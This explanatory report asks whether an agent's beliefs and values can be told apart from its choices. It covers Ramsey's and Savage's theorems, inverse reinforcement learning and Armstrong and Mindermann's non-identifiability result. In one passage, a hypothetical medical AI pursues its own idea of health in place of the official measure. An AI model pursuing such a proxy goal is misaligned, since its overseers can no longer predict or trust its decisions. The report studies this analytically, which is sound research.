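# Can an AI system's beliefs be separated from its values by observing its choices?

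## How choices depend on both beliefs and values

Decision theory studies how agents choose when they do not know what will happen. An agent is anything that picks between options, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the usual view is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values together determine what it chooses, though some philosophers dispute this. People also infer what someone believes and wants from what that person does. The question for an AI system is whether its choices alone are enough to tell its beliefs apart from its values. Philosophers and economists have worked on the general problem since 1926, when the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote an essay on measuring belief. Machine-learning researchers came to it much later, when they tried to infer a system's goals from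 its behaviour.

Different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice, even one as small as whether to carry an umbrella to work. Suppose someone rates the nuisance of carrying it as 1 on a scale of bother. They might be 90% sure of rain and mind a soaking only a little, rating it 2, or they might give rain a 30% chance but hate a soaking, rating it 6. Leaving the umbrella at home then means an average bother of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in the first case and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 in the second. Since 1.8 is worse than 1, they take the umbrella in both cases.

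Many other explanations also fit. If the person chooses sensibly, taking the umbrella shows only that their confidence in rain, multiplied by the loss from a soaking, is more than 1. This could mean a confidence of 0.5 and a loss of 3, or a confidence of 0.01 and a loss of 200. Watching the same person on a hundred identical mornings would not show which explanation is right.

### States, acts and utilities

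Decision theorists describe a problem like this with standard terms. A *state* is one complete way that everything outside the agent's control might turn out. An *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains, whether heavily or lightly. An *outcome* is a result the agent cares about, such as arriving wet. An *act* is an option described by its outcome in each state. For example, leaving the umbrella at home is the act whose outcome is "wet" if it rains and "dry with free hands" if it does not.

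A *credence* is the agent's degree of belief that something is true, from 0 to 1. The function P assigns credences to events. A *utility*, u, is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to that outcome. The table gives the umbrella case in these terms, with losses as negative utilities.

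| Act | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it, with credence 0.9 in rain | −2 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Leave it, with credence 0.3 in rain | −6 | 0 | −1.8 |

Utilities must contain more information than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which the probability of rain is 0.6. Walking dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, walking dry with one 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead, their order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. Leaving it would then be the better choice, so the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter. The zero point and the unit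 do not, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

*Preference* is the agent's ranking of options, and it is easy to confuse with choice. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. Many economists follow "revealed preference theory", on which preferences just represent how the agent chooses or would choose. The difference matters when the agent has no opinion. Someone made to choose between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty will name one, and an observer who equates preference with choice will record a ranking that may never have existed. An agent that finds two options exactly equal also has to take one of them, so in practice an observer has to look for the point at which a slightly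 better offer changes the choice.

### What a representation theorem proves

A *representation theorem* proves that numerical functions can describe any preferences that meet certain conditions, called its axioms. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott (2024) separates two things that such theorems usually establish. The existence part establishes that there is at least one such description. For expected utility, this means there is some P and some u such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The uniqueness part shows which other descriptions of the same kind would also fit the preferences.

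Separating beliefs from values depends on finding a unique numerical description of someone's preferences, and some well-known theorems guarantee only that a description exists. If somebody ranks three holidays from worst to best, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 describe the ranking, but so do 1, 2 and 100. The mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked with a framework in which acts, events and outcomes are all propositions. Their axioms guarantee a probability function and a utility function that fit the preferences, but other pairs fit them too, and those pairs can differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

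Axioms also come in two kinds. A *rationality axiom* requires consistency. Transitivity, the standard example, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. A *structure axiom* requires enough options or events to make measurement possible, and does not concern the agent's rationality. Elliott warns that an impressive uniqueness result may depend heavily on strong structure axioms, or on a decision to consider only one form of description.

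### Ramsey's method

Measuring a utility is easy if everyone agrees on the chances. Suppose somebody likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Measuring a credence is just as easy for someone who already knows the utilities. An observer who knows neither seems unable to start, because each measurement needs the result of the other. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reads Ramsey's essay as a solution to this problem. The solution is to find one event whose credence the observer can work out without knowing any utilities.

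Take a coin and two prizes, a better one b and a worse one w. Offer the agent a bet that pays b on heads and w on tails, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. Suppose the agent does not care which of the bets it gets. If p is its credence in heads, then

p·u(b) + (1 − p)·u(w) = p·u(w) + (1 − p)·u(b),

which rearranges to (2p − 1)·(u(b) − u(w)) = 0. The agent prefers b to w, so the second bracket is not zero, and p has to be 1/2. It makes no difference how much better b is.

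The observer can now use the half-probability event to build a utility scale. Let b be £100 and w be nothing, and set u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. If the agent finds £40 for sure exactly as good as a coin flip between £100 and nothing, £40 has a utility of 0.5. If the agent finds £65 for sure exactly as good as a coin flip between £40 and £100, £65 has a utility of 0.75. The observer can keep halving the gaps in utility indefinitely. Suppose the resulting scale gives £85 a utility of 0.9 and £19 a utility of 0.3.

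Credences in everything else come last. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, sets out this step with a third, medium prize m. For any event E, look for an m such that the agent is indifferent between getting m for certain and a bet that pays b if E happens and w otherwise. An agent that maximises expected utility must then have

u(m) = P(E)·u(b) + (1 − P(E))·u(w),

and so

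P(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

If both possible umbrella carriers value money in the way just described, bets can distinguish them even though carrying the umbrella could not. The one who is nearly sure of rain finds a £100 bet on rain exactly as good as a certain £85, which has a utility of 0.9, so their credence in rain is (0.9 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.9. The one who hates getting wet finds the same bet exactly as good as £19, which has a utility of 0.3, so their credence is 0.3. Ramsey fixes the utilities first because reading the first person's credence straight off the money would have given 0.85. The choice of utility scale doesn't affect the result. With u(w) = 20 and u(b) = 70, for example, £85 has a utility of 65, and the credence is still 45/50 = 0.9. Further coin bets can place getting soaked on the same scale as the money, which completes the explanation of the umbrella choice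 by showing how much each person minds getting wet.

For this to work, the coin toss must be what Ramsey calls *ethically neutral*, meaning that its outcome does not matter to the agent in itself. Bradley's example of an ethically neutral proposition is a dust storm on Mars. If the bets instead depended on a win for the agent's favourite team, the agent's feelings about the win could change what the prizes were worth, and indifference between the bets would no longer show a credence of 1/2. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, thinks there are good reasons to doubt that any ethically neutral propositions exist, and proves versions of the theorem that avoid the problem.

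Bets on rain require a related assumption, *state-independent utility*, which means that £100 is worth the same to the agent in wet weather as in dry. The whole method also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Ramsey knew that people do not always do so, but he called the theory "a useful approximation to the truth" and pointed out that physicists also measure things using theories they know to be false. Neth argues that much weaker axioms are enough.

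Ramsey imagines an experimenter who convinces the subject that they have "the power of the Almighty" and can deliver any prize on offer, including whole possible worlds. A further, practical worry is that anyone who believed this would presumably revise many of their other beliefs, and the experimenter would then be measuring the revised ones. Bradley has suggested asking the subject to choose as if the options were available. That probably helps, but the evidence then depends less on observed choices and more on what people say they would choose.

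### Savage's version

Ramsey never gave a full proof, and most later work builds on the statistician Leonard Savage instead. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Ramsey finds utilities first and uses them to work out credences, while Savage starts with beliefs, and at first only compares them. If an agent would rather stake a good prize on rain than on heads, it treats rain as more likely than heads. Neth uses the term *test acts* for such bets, which give a better prize if a named event happens and a worse one otherwise. The agent's choices between test acts show how it ranks events by likelihood, and this ranking is its *comparative probability*.

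To turn the ordering into numbers, Savage assumes that the agent can divide the states ever more finely, for example by tossing a coin repeatedly. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the agent treats them all as equally likely, and ranks rain as more likely than any 921 of them together but less likely than any 922. Its credence in rain then lies between 921/1,024 and 922/1,024, or about 0.9. More tosses narrow the range further. This method needs only two prizes, whereas Ramsey's needs prizes at every value in between. Savage derives utilities afterwards. For an agent that meets all his axioms, there is exactly one probability function and one utility function, apart from the free choice of the utility scale's zero and unit.

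Savage's agent has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including strange ones, such as an act that gives a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Describing outcomes in more detail makes this problem worse. A swimsuit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis courts, so utilities stay independent of the state only if the outcome is "a swimsuit at the beach" rather than just "a swimsuit". But then the agent must also rank an act that gives it a swimsuit at the beach when everyone goes to the tennis courts. Nobody can offer such an act, so no observed choice can reveal how the agent ranks it.

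### Policies and reward functions

A bet is a single decision, but many agents act repeatedly, and each action affects what they can do next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, call such an agent's current position its "state". Savage uses that word differently, so "situation" avoids confusion.

A cleaning robot, for example, chooses one action each hour. When its battery is full, it cleans, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves the battery low. When its battery is low, it can either return to its dock or keep cleaning. Returning earns no reward and refills the battery. Cleaning earns another reward of 1 but might strand the robot; if it doesn't, the battery stays low. A stranded robot spends an hour waiting for rescue, for which it gets a negative reward, and starts again with a full battery.

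The robot's *reward function*, R, gives a number for how good each action is for the robot in each situation. Its believed transition probabilities, T, are its credences about which situation will follow from each action. A discount factor, β, reduces the weight of a reward for each hour of delay, so with β = 0.9, a reward of 1 an hour from now counts as 0.9. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives what the agent does, or how likely it is to do it, in each situation. "Clean when the battery is full, dock when it is low" is a policy.

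Suppose an observer sees this policy. The robot may think that cleaning on has a 0.5 chance of stranding it, at a loss of 2, or a 0.1 chance, at a loss of 10. With β = 0.9, both give the same results. Starting from a low battery, docking every time is worth about 4.74 in total discounted reward, while cleaning on once and docking from then on is worth about 4.36. As in the umbrella problem, the observer can't tell which belief and loss the robot has, although here its choices are spread over time.

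*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ramsey's experimenter designs the bets, but an IRL researcher often can't choose the situations in which the agent acts. The standard set-up removes the question of belief by assuming that the agent knows the true transition probabilities. Even with this assumption and a perfectly rational agent, IRL in general has no unique answer. For example, if the robot and the researcher both know that the chance of stranding is 0.5, the robot's docking shows only that its penalty for stranding is more than about 1.17.

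## What behaviour leaves open even when the agent is assumed rational

Even when an observer knows the agent's beliefs, a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One of these functions gives every action in every situation the same reward, so no action can be a mistake. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes another, which gives a positive reward to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but this rule of thumb may not pick the agent's own reward function.

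An observer can learn more from an agent that varies its choices. If the robot docks in 59% of its low-battery hours and cleans in the rest, the split shows how strongly it prefers docking. Economists have modelled such agents since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, and machine-learning researchers later arrived at almost the same mathematics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. Researchers in both usually assume that the agent maximises expected reward given its beliefs. An observer who didn't know how rational the agent was would have even more possible explanations for its choices.

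### The softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation

The standard model gives the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s as

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s, and exp(x) means e to the power x. This is the *softmax* rule. Q(s,a) is the *action value*, the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes a now and follows its policy afterwards. The number σ sets how random the choices are. When σ is close to zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large the agent chooses almost evenly.

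Action values combine the reward now with what the agent expects later:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + β Σ T(s′|s,a)·V(s′), with V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

Here T(s′|s,a) is the agent's credence that situation s′ will follow if it takes action a in s, and V(s′) is the value to the agent of being in s′. The first sum runs over the possible next situations and the second over the actions. The two formulas together are called the *soft Bellman equation*. It is "soft" because V is a smoothed version of the largest action value. V exceeds that largest value by at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

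The two fields disagree about why the choices vary. Economists suppose that the agent sees small, passing influences on the reward that the observer does not. Machine-learning researchers usually suppose that the agent gets a bonus for spreading its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts predict the same behaviour when their scales match, so no amount of data on choices could show which is right.

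### Counting the unknowns

Dividing one choice probability by another and taking logarithms gives

σ log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

A policy therefore reveals only the differences between action values in the same situation. With σ = 1, the robot's 59–41 split means that it values docking about 0.36 more than cleaning. The two values could be 7.0 and 6.6 or 1.0 and 0.6, and we can't tell from the split how much of either comes from the immediate reward and how much from the robot's expectations.

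Suppose the robot had two actions in each of its three situations (full battery, low battery and stranded). Its policy would contain three free numbers, since the two probabilities in each situation add up to 1. A full explanation needs six rewards, one for each action in each situation. It also needs twelve numbers for the beliefs, because each of the six situation-action pairs can lead to three situations, and two probabilities fix the third. The discount factor brings the total to 19 unknowns, with only three observed numbers to determine them. The econometrician John Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic choice models have this problem in general, and more data of the same kind does not help.

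Knowing the beliefs and the discount factor still leaves six rewards and three observations. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward function R with

R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + β Σ h(s′)T(s′|s,a) − h(s).

The agent's behaviour stays exactly the same. The new terms add h(s′) when the agent reaches the next situation and subtract it an hour later. Over time everything cancels except the first subtraction, h(s), which is the same whichever action the agent takes. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it leaves optimal policies unchanged, and in 2002 the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved, for dynamic discrete choice, that rewards producing the same choices can differ only in this way. Cao and colleagues have a version for machine learning, in which any choice of values V(s) fits a given policy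 and each choice corresponds to exactly one reward function.

If h is the agent's own value function V, the new reward is σ log π(a|s), which is σ times the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Every state then has a value of zero, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so the terms for the future vanish from the soft Bellman equation. This trivial reward therefore fits the policy perfectly whatever the agent believes about the consequences of its actions.

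### How a false belief passes for a value

Now suppose that the observer is wrong about the agent's beliefs. Write T′ for what the agent believes and T for what the observer assumes it believes. The agent's action values are

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + β Σ T′(s′|s,a)·V(s′).

The observer looks for a reward function that produces these action values with T in place of T′. The following one does:

R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + β Σ V(s′)·(T′(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a)).

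Adding the future value that the observer expects, β Σ T(s′|s,a)·V(s′), to the corrected reward cancels the terms in T. This leaves R(s,a) + β Σ T′(s′|s,a)·V(s′), which is Q(s,a). All the action values match, so the policy does too. Substituting the observer's T and the agent's own V into Cao and colleagues' theorem gives the formula for the corrected reward. The correction is large when the agent is badly wrong about its chances of reaching a situation it cares about.

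Take the robot with σ = 1 and β = 0.9, and as before let it choose only when its battery is low. It gets 1 for cleaning, 0 for docking and −2 for being stranded. It believes that cleaning on a low battery has a 0.5 chance of stranding it, but the true chance is 0.1, and the observer assumes that the robot knows this. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives a value of about 7.52 for having a low battery and 4.99 for being stranded, and the robot cleans 41% of the time. The observer's formula then gives a reward for cleaning on a low battery of

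1 + 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (4.99 − 7.52) ≈ 0.09.

The observer concludes that the robot hardly values cleaning when its battery is low. The robot actually values cleaning as much as ever but overestimates the risk of getting stranded. Reward shaping gives another explanation, in which cleaning still has a reward of 1 but being stranded has a reward of −12.1. The table shows how often the robot would clean on a low battery under each explanation, now and after two possible changes.

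| Explanation | Now | Robot learns that the chance is 0.1 | Stranding becomes impossible, and the robot knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True one: believes 0.5, cleaning 1, stranding −2 | 41% | 69% | 77% |
| Believes 0.1, cleaning 0.09, stranding −2 | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| Believes 0.1, cleaning 1, stranding −12.1 | 41% | 41% | 77% |
| Any belief, reward log π(a\|s) | 41% | 41% | 41% |

All four explanations fit the robot's present behaviour perfectly, but they differ on what would change it. Someone who wanted the robot to clean more could tell it the real odds, but an observer who believed any of the three false explanations would expect this to have no effect.

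*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) measured such errors in grid-world simulations. A move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, and the simulated people underestimated that chance. The error in the inferred rewards was closely related to how much the false belief changed behaviour, and small changes in behaviour led to small errors. The robot's false belief changes its behaviour considerably, since with the right belief it would clean 69% of the time.

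### The standard remedies

Economists usually handle this problem with the standard IRL assumption that the agent knows the true transition probabilities, which they call *rational expectations*. The observer can estimate those probabilities by recording what follows each action, so the twelve beliefs are no longer unknown. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It hardly helps anyone trying to separate beliefs from values, because it assigns beliefs to the agent without evidence of what the agent believes. The same assumption misled the robot's observer.

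The rewards still need pinning down, and Magnac and Thesmar did this by supposing that the observer already knows the reward for one action in each situation, the *anchor action*. In Rust's well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. If a* is the anchor action in situation s, the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation together give

V(s) = R(s,a*) + β Σ T(s′|s,a*)·V(s′) − σ log π(a*|s).

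V is the only unknown, and there is one equation for each situation, so the observer can solve for V and then work out the other rewards.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous". Both are right, because any choice of anchor rewards can fit any policy. The data therefore can never contradict a wrong anchor, and the mistake shows only when the environment changes and the predictions fail. Even a correct anchor doesn't protect against false beliefs. Suppose the robot's observer knows every reward except the one for cleaning on a low battery. The 59% docking rate then correctly gives a value of about 7.52 for having a low battery, but calculating the missing reward from that value uses the observer's T, and the result is again 0.09.

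Another remedy is to observe the agent in two environments. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward function stays the same while the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Comparing the two policies gives one equation for each action in each situation, and the unknowns are the values of the situations in each environment. With three situations and two actions, there are six equations and six unknowns. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from a constant added to every reward. If they differ only slightly, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) studies the same approach with two or three agents that share a reward function, including two that differ only in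 how heavily they discount the future.

The two-environment theorem again requires the observer to know the transition probabilities that the agent is using. If the agent has false beliefs, there may be no reward function that fits both policies, which would show the observer that some assumption is wrong. But a wrong reward function can also fit both. The robot cleans 41% of the time before stranding becomes impossible and 77% afterwards. This rules out the explanation that cleaning is worth only 0.09, but the explanation that stranding carries a penalty of 12.1 predicts both figures correctly. An observer who relied on these two environments could therefore become more confident in a penalty six times too large.

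Some researchers try to infer beliefs and rewards together. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats actions that look like mistakes as nearly optimal for someone who misunderstands how their actions affect the world. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, estimating this misunderstanding led to more accurate inferences about what people were trying to do. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) estimates an agent's reward function and its assumptions about the task at the same time. Its method recovered both for a simulated agent whose true settings the researchers knew.

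These methods allow only beliefs and rewards that a few parameters can describe. For instance, if an observer knew all the robot's rewards and everything about its beliefs except its credence in getting stranded, the 41% would be enough to work out that credence. The results are only as good as the choice of what to leave out. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) examines people who must give something up to get information, and shows that an economist who knows their utilities can in principle recover even mistaken prior beliefs from their decisions. Without knowing those beliefs, though, the economist can recover only some features of one of the utility functions.

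### What an observer can still predict

Some predictions can be made without knowing which reward function is right. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that important classes of predictions are the same for all the rewards that fit. A simple example is predicting the effect of a change to the rewards alone. Suppose the robot's owner adds a reward of 1 for docking and changes nothing else. Reward shaping doesn't affect behaviour as long as the transition probabilities stay the same, so all three of the observer's explanations, in which the robot believes the chance is 0.1, predict that it will now clean 26% of the time. In fact it will clean 21% of the time, because the observer's assumption about its beliefs is false and it still believes the chance is 0.5.

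Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent when the observer can see its utility in the data but doesn't know its beliefs. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility. They also assume *grounding*, which means that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. The unknown beliefs are the agent's *world model*, its account of what causes what, which determines what it expects to happen when somebody changes the environment.

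In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows from experience how often patients do well on each, and how often they have a certain level of blood pressure, which 40% of them do. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that gives them that level. On treatment B, all of the original 40% did well. Nobody has seen what happens to the other 60% when a drug changes their blood pressure, so the AI could believe that none of them will do well or that all of them will. Its expected success rate for B could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. On treatment A, half of the 40% did well, so the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The AI might think B's success rate is as much as 0.4 lower than A's or as much as 0.8 higher, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

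Better data can let the observer rule out a choice. If 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, and 80% of all patients had it and did well on B, while only 30% had it and did well on A, the AI would have to expect at least 0.8 from B and at most 0.4 from A, so the observer could be sure it would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds for this kind of change are exact, meaning that whenever the bounds fail to rule out a decision, some world model fits all the observed behaviour and makes that decision the best one. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the bounds. If the agent learns only that something about the patients has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much data there is.

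An observer can also derive bounds when the agent is imperfectly informed, but they are wider. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be wrong by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the most by which it might think B worse than A grows from 0.4 to 0.55. It is harder to infer how the agent sees its own decisions. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, from the agent's point of view, if the agent believes the decision would have had the same expected utility for a person from a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with the agent believing that its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent meant to be unfair.

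Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something slightly different from the utility in the data, such as its own idea of health instead of the official measure. If the AI counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who do well on the official measure, it might think B worse than A by at most 0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, that limit rises to 1, the largest possible value, and the AI's past decisions no longer help predict what it will do with the new patients.

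## The argument that unknown rationality makes any values possible

So far, this report has assumed that the agent chooses well given its beliefs, or that its lapses follow a known pattern such as the softmax rule. People fit neither assumption. They put things off, forget them, and offer more money for a box of chocolates after looking at an unrelated large number. An observer who doesn't know an agent's faults can interpret any action as either something the agent wanted or a mistake.

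In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed a seemingly easy version of the problem. An observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thought this was wide open, and very tough even for simple decisions in a toy universe. The table predicts the person perfectly, but a machine that relied on it could only copy them, mistakes included. To serve the person's goals better than the person does, the machine would have to distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, can't show which parts are mistakes.

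In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) stated the problem mathematically. They proved that a complete record of behaviour is compatible with any values, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

### Planners and rewards

A *planner*, g, maps a reward function to a policy. It contains all of the agent's skill, errors and biases. An agent with reward function R and planner g follows the policy g(R), and a pair (g, R) is *compatible* with an observed policy π if g(R) = π. The observer must find the right pair.

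Theorem 1 in the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner g such that g(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem's second half is that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. Observing a policy therefore rules out the planners that can't produce it, but it doesn't rule out any reward functions.

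Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the result matters because the observer already has an exact description of the environment and the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Further observation could add nothing. A situation can contain the agent's entire history, so the policy can also cover many different environments. The policy also includes what the agent would say. If a person would say "I wish I smoked less" when asked, the observer still has to decide whether the person is sincere, confused or just being polite. Seeing an agent in more environments often narrows down its possible rewards if it is known to be rational, but need not narrow them at all if its rationality is unknown.

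Bayesian statistics doesn't get round the problem either. To work out how probable π is for an agent with reward function R, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,g)·P(g).

Here P stands for the observer's own probabilities. To calculate the sum, the observer needs P(g), the probability they assign to each planner before seeing any behaviour, and they cannot derive it from the policy.

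Acting cautiously also fails to guarantee a tolerable result whatever the agent wants. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between the total reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. Suppose a helper takes over the agent's decisions and follows some policy. If the true reward function is R, the helper's regret is the best possible total minus the helper's total. If it is −R, with every reward reversed, the regret is the helper's total (still measured by R) minus the worst possible total. Whatever the helper does, the two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst possible totals, so at least one of them is at least half that difference. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.9, the largest possible regret in the example below is 20, and the helper risks a regret of at least 10 whatever policy it follows.

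Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this half-maximal bound in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, saw little novelty in reusing the bound and advised them to emphasize simplicity instead.

### Degenerate pairs

Explanations like the absurd planner in the proof of Theorem 1 are hard to exclude on principle, even if nobody would take that planner seriously. A version of the earlier cleaning robot illustrates the difficulty. This robot never gets stranded and can clean or dock whether its battery is full or low. Cleaning still earns 1 on a full battery, but only 0.4 on a low one, because the suction is weak. With β = 0.9, the best policy is still to clean when the battery is full and dock when it is low, and the robot follows this policy.

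A sensible observer would conclude that the robot likes cleaning and plans ahead. The table gives this explanation and four others that predict the same behaviour.

| Planner | Rewards on full battery (clean, dock) | Rewards on low battery (clean, dock) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead to get the most reward | 1, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the rewards are | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Greedy: takes the largest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
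| Reversed greedy: takes the smallest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Plans ahead to get the least reward | −1, 0 | −0.4, 0 |

The second, third and fourth rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's *degenerate pairs*. The indifferent robot wants nothing and cleans out of habit. The greedy robot wants only to do whatever it does. The reversed greedy robot hates doing what it does and always picks the worst option. The last row applies the same reversal to the sensible explanation. In general, if −g is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −g(R) = g(−R), then −g(−R) = g(R) = π. Any explanation that fits therefore has a counterpart that fits equally well, in which the agent wants the opposite and is very bad at getting it.

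An engineer who wanted to give the robot what it values would fit a bigger battery under the first reading, but stop it from cleaning under the last. A later blog post on the paper, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts this with physics. No evidence could favour general relativity over a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity requires, but this hardly matters because both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of what people want can also make the same predictions, but a machine built to maximise the values in one would create a very different world from a machine built to maximise the values in the other.

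### Why short descriptions do not settle it

Scientists usually dismiss the angels with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. The degenerate pairs don't score worse by this measure, even though they look contrived. Some invented numbers show why.

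Suppose the shortest program for the policy π is 10,000 bits long. For any compatible pair (g, R), applying g to R yields π, and the instruction to do so might take 20 bits. No compatible pair can then be shorter than 9,980 bits, or it would provide a program for π shorter than the shortest one. The indifferent pair consists of the 10,000-bit program, an instruction to ignore the reward function, and a reward function that is always zero. If the additions take 30 bits, the pair is at most 10,030 bits long, which is within 50 bits of the simplest possible pair. The greedy pair instead adds a line that gives a reward of 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise, plus a planner that picks the action with the largest reward. Reversing the greedy pair takes a couple of minus signs.

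Propositions 7 and 8, both of which come with proofs, make this exact. Suppose that, in some programming language, each of these conversions adds at most c bits to a pair. Then all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7), and the reversed twin (−g, −R) of any compatible pair is within c bits of the original (Proposition 8).

These results prove less than the paper's title suggests, because the sensible pair might itself be the simplest. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of 50 bits would favour the shorter explanation by about a million billion to one. An explanation "close to the simplest" could therefore still be extremely improbable. The NeurIPS reviewer had a related complaint about the submitted draft, which gave no upper limit for the constant c, and the paper leaves it to intuition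 how small c should be.

To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann offer Conjecture 9, that a reasonable account of a person's planner and rewards is not close to the simplest one. By "reasonable" they mean in line with human judgements about rationality. They give three arguments for the conjecture but do not claim to prove it.

- A reasonable pair has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. It must determine how far each decision falls short of the best one, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The degenerate pairs make all of this trivial, since two of them imply no regret at all and the third implies the same loss at every step.
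- Much of this detail seems to come from the judge and not from the behaviour. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways in one study, and in another, people disagreed about which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle were rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour for a very long time, and have not found one.

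The first argument gives only half of what the conjecture needs. A reasonable account of a person is certainly complicated, but so is the person's behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might work by computing what a real planner does with a real reward function. In that case, the degenerate pairs' copy of π would already contain the sensible pair. For example, the shortest description of a chess program's moves, over all possible positions, is likely to be a search procedure and a reward for winning. The second argument is better, because it gives a reason to think that the sensible pair contains information that π lacks. The third is weak, since nobody has written a short program that predicts a person's behaviour either.

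The reversed twin is harder to rule out than the degenerate pairs. Even for the chess program, the description "wants to win and picks the best move" is about as long as "wants to lose and picks the worst move". One might be a few bits shorter, but which one would depend on details of the programming language, and no amount of observed behaviour would change the odds between them.

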